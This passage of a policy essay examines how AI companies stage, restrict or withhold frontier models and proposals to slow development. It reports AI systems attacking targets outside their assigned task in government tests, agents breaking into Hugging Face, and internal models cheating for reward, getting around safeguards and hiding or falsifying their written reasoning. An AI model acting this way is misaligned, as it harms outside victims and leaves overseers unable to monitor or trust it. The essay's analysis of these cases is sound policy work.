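The estimate is crude. Anthropic seems to have reported many of the flaws in September and October, so the average number waiting for a fix was probably lower than 3,000 and the true rate of fixes higher. But even with an average of 2,000, fixing half would take about 14 months. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. A better measure would follow one batch of flaws from the day maintainers received the reports.

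All flaws count equally in these numbers, but sensible defenders fix the most dangerous ones first, so a four-month buffer could prevent more than 12 per cent of the harm. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and an attacker may need just one open flaw. Measures that do not depend on finding every flaw, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good records of activity, are useful because they can still help when other defences fail.

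Software is also an easier case than biology, because a patch can reach millions of computers in a day, while vaccines have to be made in factories. If a model gave novices serious help in making a dangerous virus, four to seven months would hardly be enough to test a new vaccine, let alone produce it for everyone. The buffer would have to start years before a model had that capability, based on a forecast.

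### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision five months after Anthropic. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has two main levels, High and Critical. Under the 2025 definition, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

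OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. Paying ChatGPT users and business customers would get a version that refuses advanced requests about hacking. Only a small group of testers could use its full cyber capabilities, though OpenAI planned to widen that group through a programme called Daybreak. In April, Anthropic had kept its whole model from the public while defenders worked with it. OpenAI let most people use Astra's other skills at once, so it depended on its filters from the first day to keep them from using the dangerous ones.

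Filters can block a user's harmful request, but a model can also do harm that nobody requested. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model launched supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. Such attacks reach victims through software they already trust.

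This is awkward for limited access, because the most trusted users get the fewest filters. Checking a user's identity does not make the model stay within its task. OpenAI later shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its task in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Models that stay inside the company

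A company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it internally. Unreleased systems have already harmed outsiders, most visibly when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A buffer against misuse could not have prevented the break-in, because it did not depend on criminals getting hold of a model.

By late 2026 the gap between internal and public models seemed to be growing. For *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Madison Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought more research could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

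The employees worried about how the models learn as well as how powerful they are. Developers train them partly by rewarding success on tasks, and a capable model can cheat to get the reward, including by getting around its safeguards. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to the people Mills spoke to, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version. Mills did not name these sources, and outsiders cannot check what they described.

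OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins during training. The spokesperson is right that withholding a release doesn't solve the problem, but this also means that a promise about releases covers only part of the danger.

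Rules about releases have the same gap. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published an argument that a government review focused on deployment would miss some of the most serious future risks, because those might come from how companies use AI internally. For instance, the EU's power to order a model off the market is of little use if the model was never released.

The gap also weakens the original case for releasing technology in stages. If the public uses a model a year behind the one in the laboratory, people adapt to capabilities the developer has already surpassed. The developer can still learn from its users, but the lessons may not apply to its strongest system. When it releases that system, the public gets the sudden jump that iterative deployment was supposed to avoid.

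### Secrecy or release

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued against secret development in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected that a company close to AGI might tell only a small group of its staff and some government officials about its progress.

Kokotajlo objected partly on safety grounds. In a secret project, only a few people under heavy pressure can look for mistakes in how the company controls its AI, while most of the world's experts don't know what to study. He also worried that whoever commanded the first such systems could use them against rivals, voters or the rest of the government before anyone else knew they existed.

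Kokotajlo once accepted the usual defence of secrecy, that an announcement would make competitors hurry. He later came to think that competitors would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that foreign spies would learn what was kept from the public, as they had with the atomic bomb.

The case against release is just as serious. Attackers can use a public model too, and one of them will eventually get past a filter that stops most of the others. Competitors can study the model's answers and train their own models on them, which shortens the buffer. Millions of customers will connect the model to their email, code and bank accounts, so if it is hard to control, a failure could spread much further than it would inside one company. Income from customers also pays for the next, more capable model.

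These two cases conflict less than they seem to. Most of Kokotajlo's worries are about what the public knows, and a company can publish what its models can do, how it tests them and what went wrong without letting everyone use the models. Independent experts can check those reports if the company gives them access. In 2026 governments reacted strongly to news about systems that hardly anyone had used.

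When a company discloses a model without releasing it, people have to take its report on trust because they can't try the model for themselves, as anyone could with ChatGPT. The company also keeps the benefits to itself for longer, including any advantage over competitors that rely on the public version. If limited access became permanent, it would create the concentration of power that Kokotajlo feared, even if the company told everyone about it.

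### Slowing the next stage

If neither release nor secrecy is safe, a developer can slow down before it builds the next model. Dario Amodei proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He had become convinced that companies needed to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He still considered a complete pause neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI could bring great benefits, and he thought people could build it safely.

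He wanted a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of the most advanced models. Governments could block companies from training or deploying a model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. This would put a checkpoint before training as well as before release.

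Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Avery Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay.

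As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. This threatens staged release because each model could make the next one arrive sooner, until people have no time to learn anything between them. A chain of models in which each helps build the next could grow by at most about six models a year with a 60-day wait, about four with a 90-day wait, and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait. The rule limits how often capability can jump but not the size of each jump, so two large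 jumps could still be more dangerous than six small ones.

OpenAI has proposed measuring the steps by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, proposes limits across the industry. According to Mills, Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicts text better has a lower score. A developer can calculate perplexity during training, long before release, without having to guess which dangerous tasks to test.

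Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a speed limit because the score depends on which text the tester chooses. More importantly, much recent progress has come from training that rewards models for completing tasks, which can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting text. These problems may be why OpenAI suggested basing its thresholds only partly on perplexity.

### Too weak, or self-serving?

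Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they are too weak. Companies could write risk reports that satisfy a law without revealing much, and tests achieve little if a bad result has no consequences. He also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had not fully kept their promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect their trade secrets. His larger complaint is that Amodei asserts that people can build powerful AI safely and promises to stop if he is wrong, but does not explain how he would find out.

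Others think the proposals mainly help Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told his followers that only the largest laboratories could afford to obey such rules, which would let them write the rules and keep others out. He added that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. The first objection is weaker if the rules cover only the most advanced models, since few small companies can train one. The second is harder to answer, because regulators can abuse the power to stop a model. Amodei himself had asked for protection against arbitrary decisions.

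The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. The company set the original date, will decide when its security is good enough, and draws the line between safety work and other research during the 14-day wait. It had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in documents filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The blog accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in such a document would be illegal, but doubts that the delay cost Anthropic much. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, although other events that day may have contributed.

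The essay coincided with a hold on releases, but news accounts differ on its scope. Lotz lists "pausing model launches" among Anthropic's voluntary steps. Tech Trenches describes a hold on the general release of some newer models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, while Freedom Bunker says it covers new frontier releases in general. The hold came soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and its shares began trading ten days later.

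Not all of Anthropic's competitors waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and claimed that the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic's restraint may persuade other companies to follow, as Amodei hopes, but one company's delay does not lengthen the buffer if another soon offers the same capability with weaker safeguards.

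A six-week delay also doesn't offset how much faster the work now goes. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.
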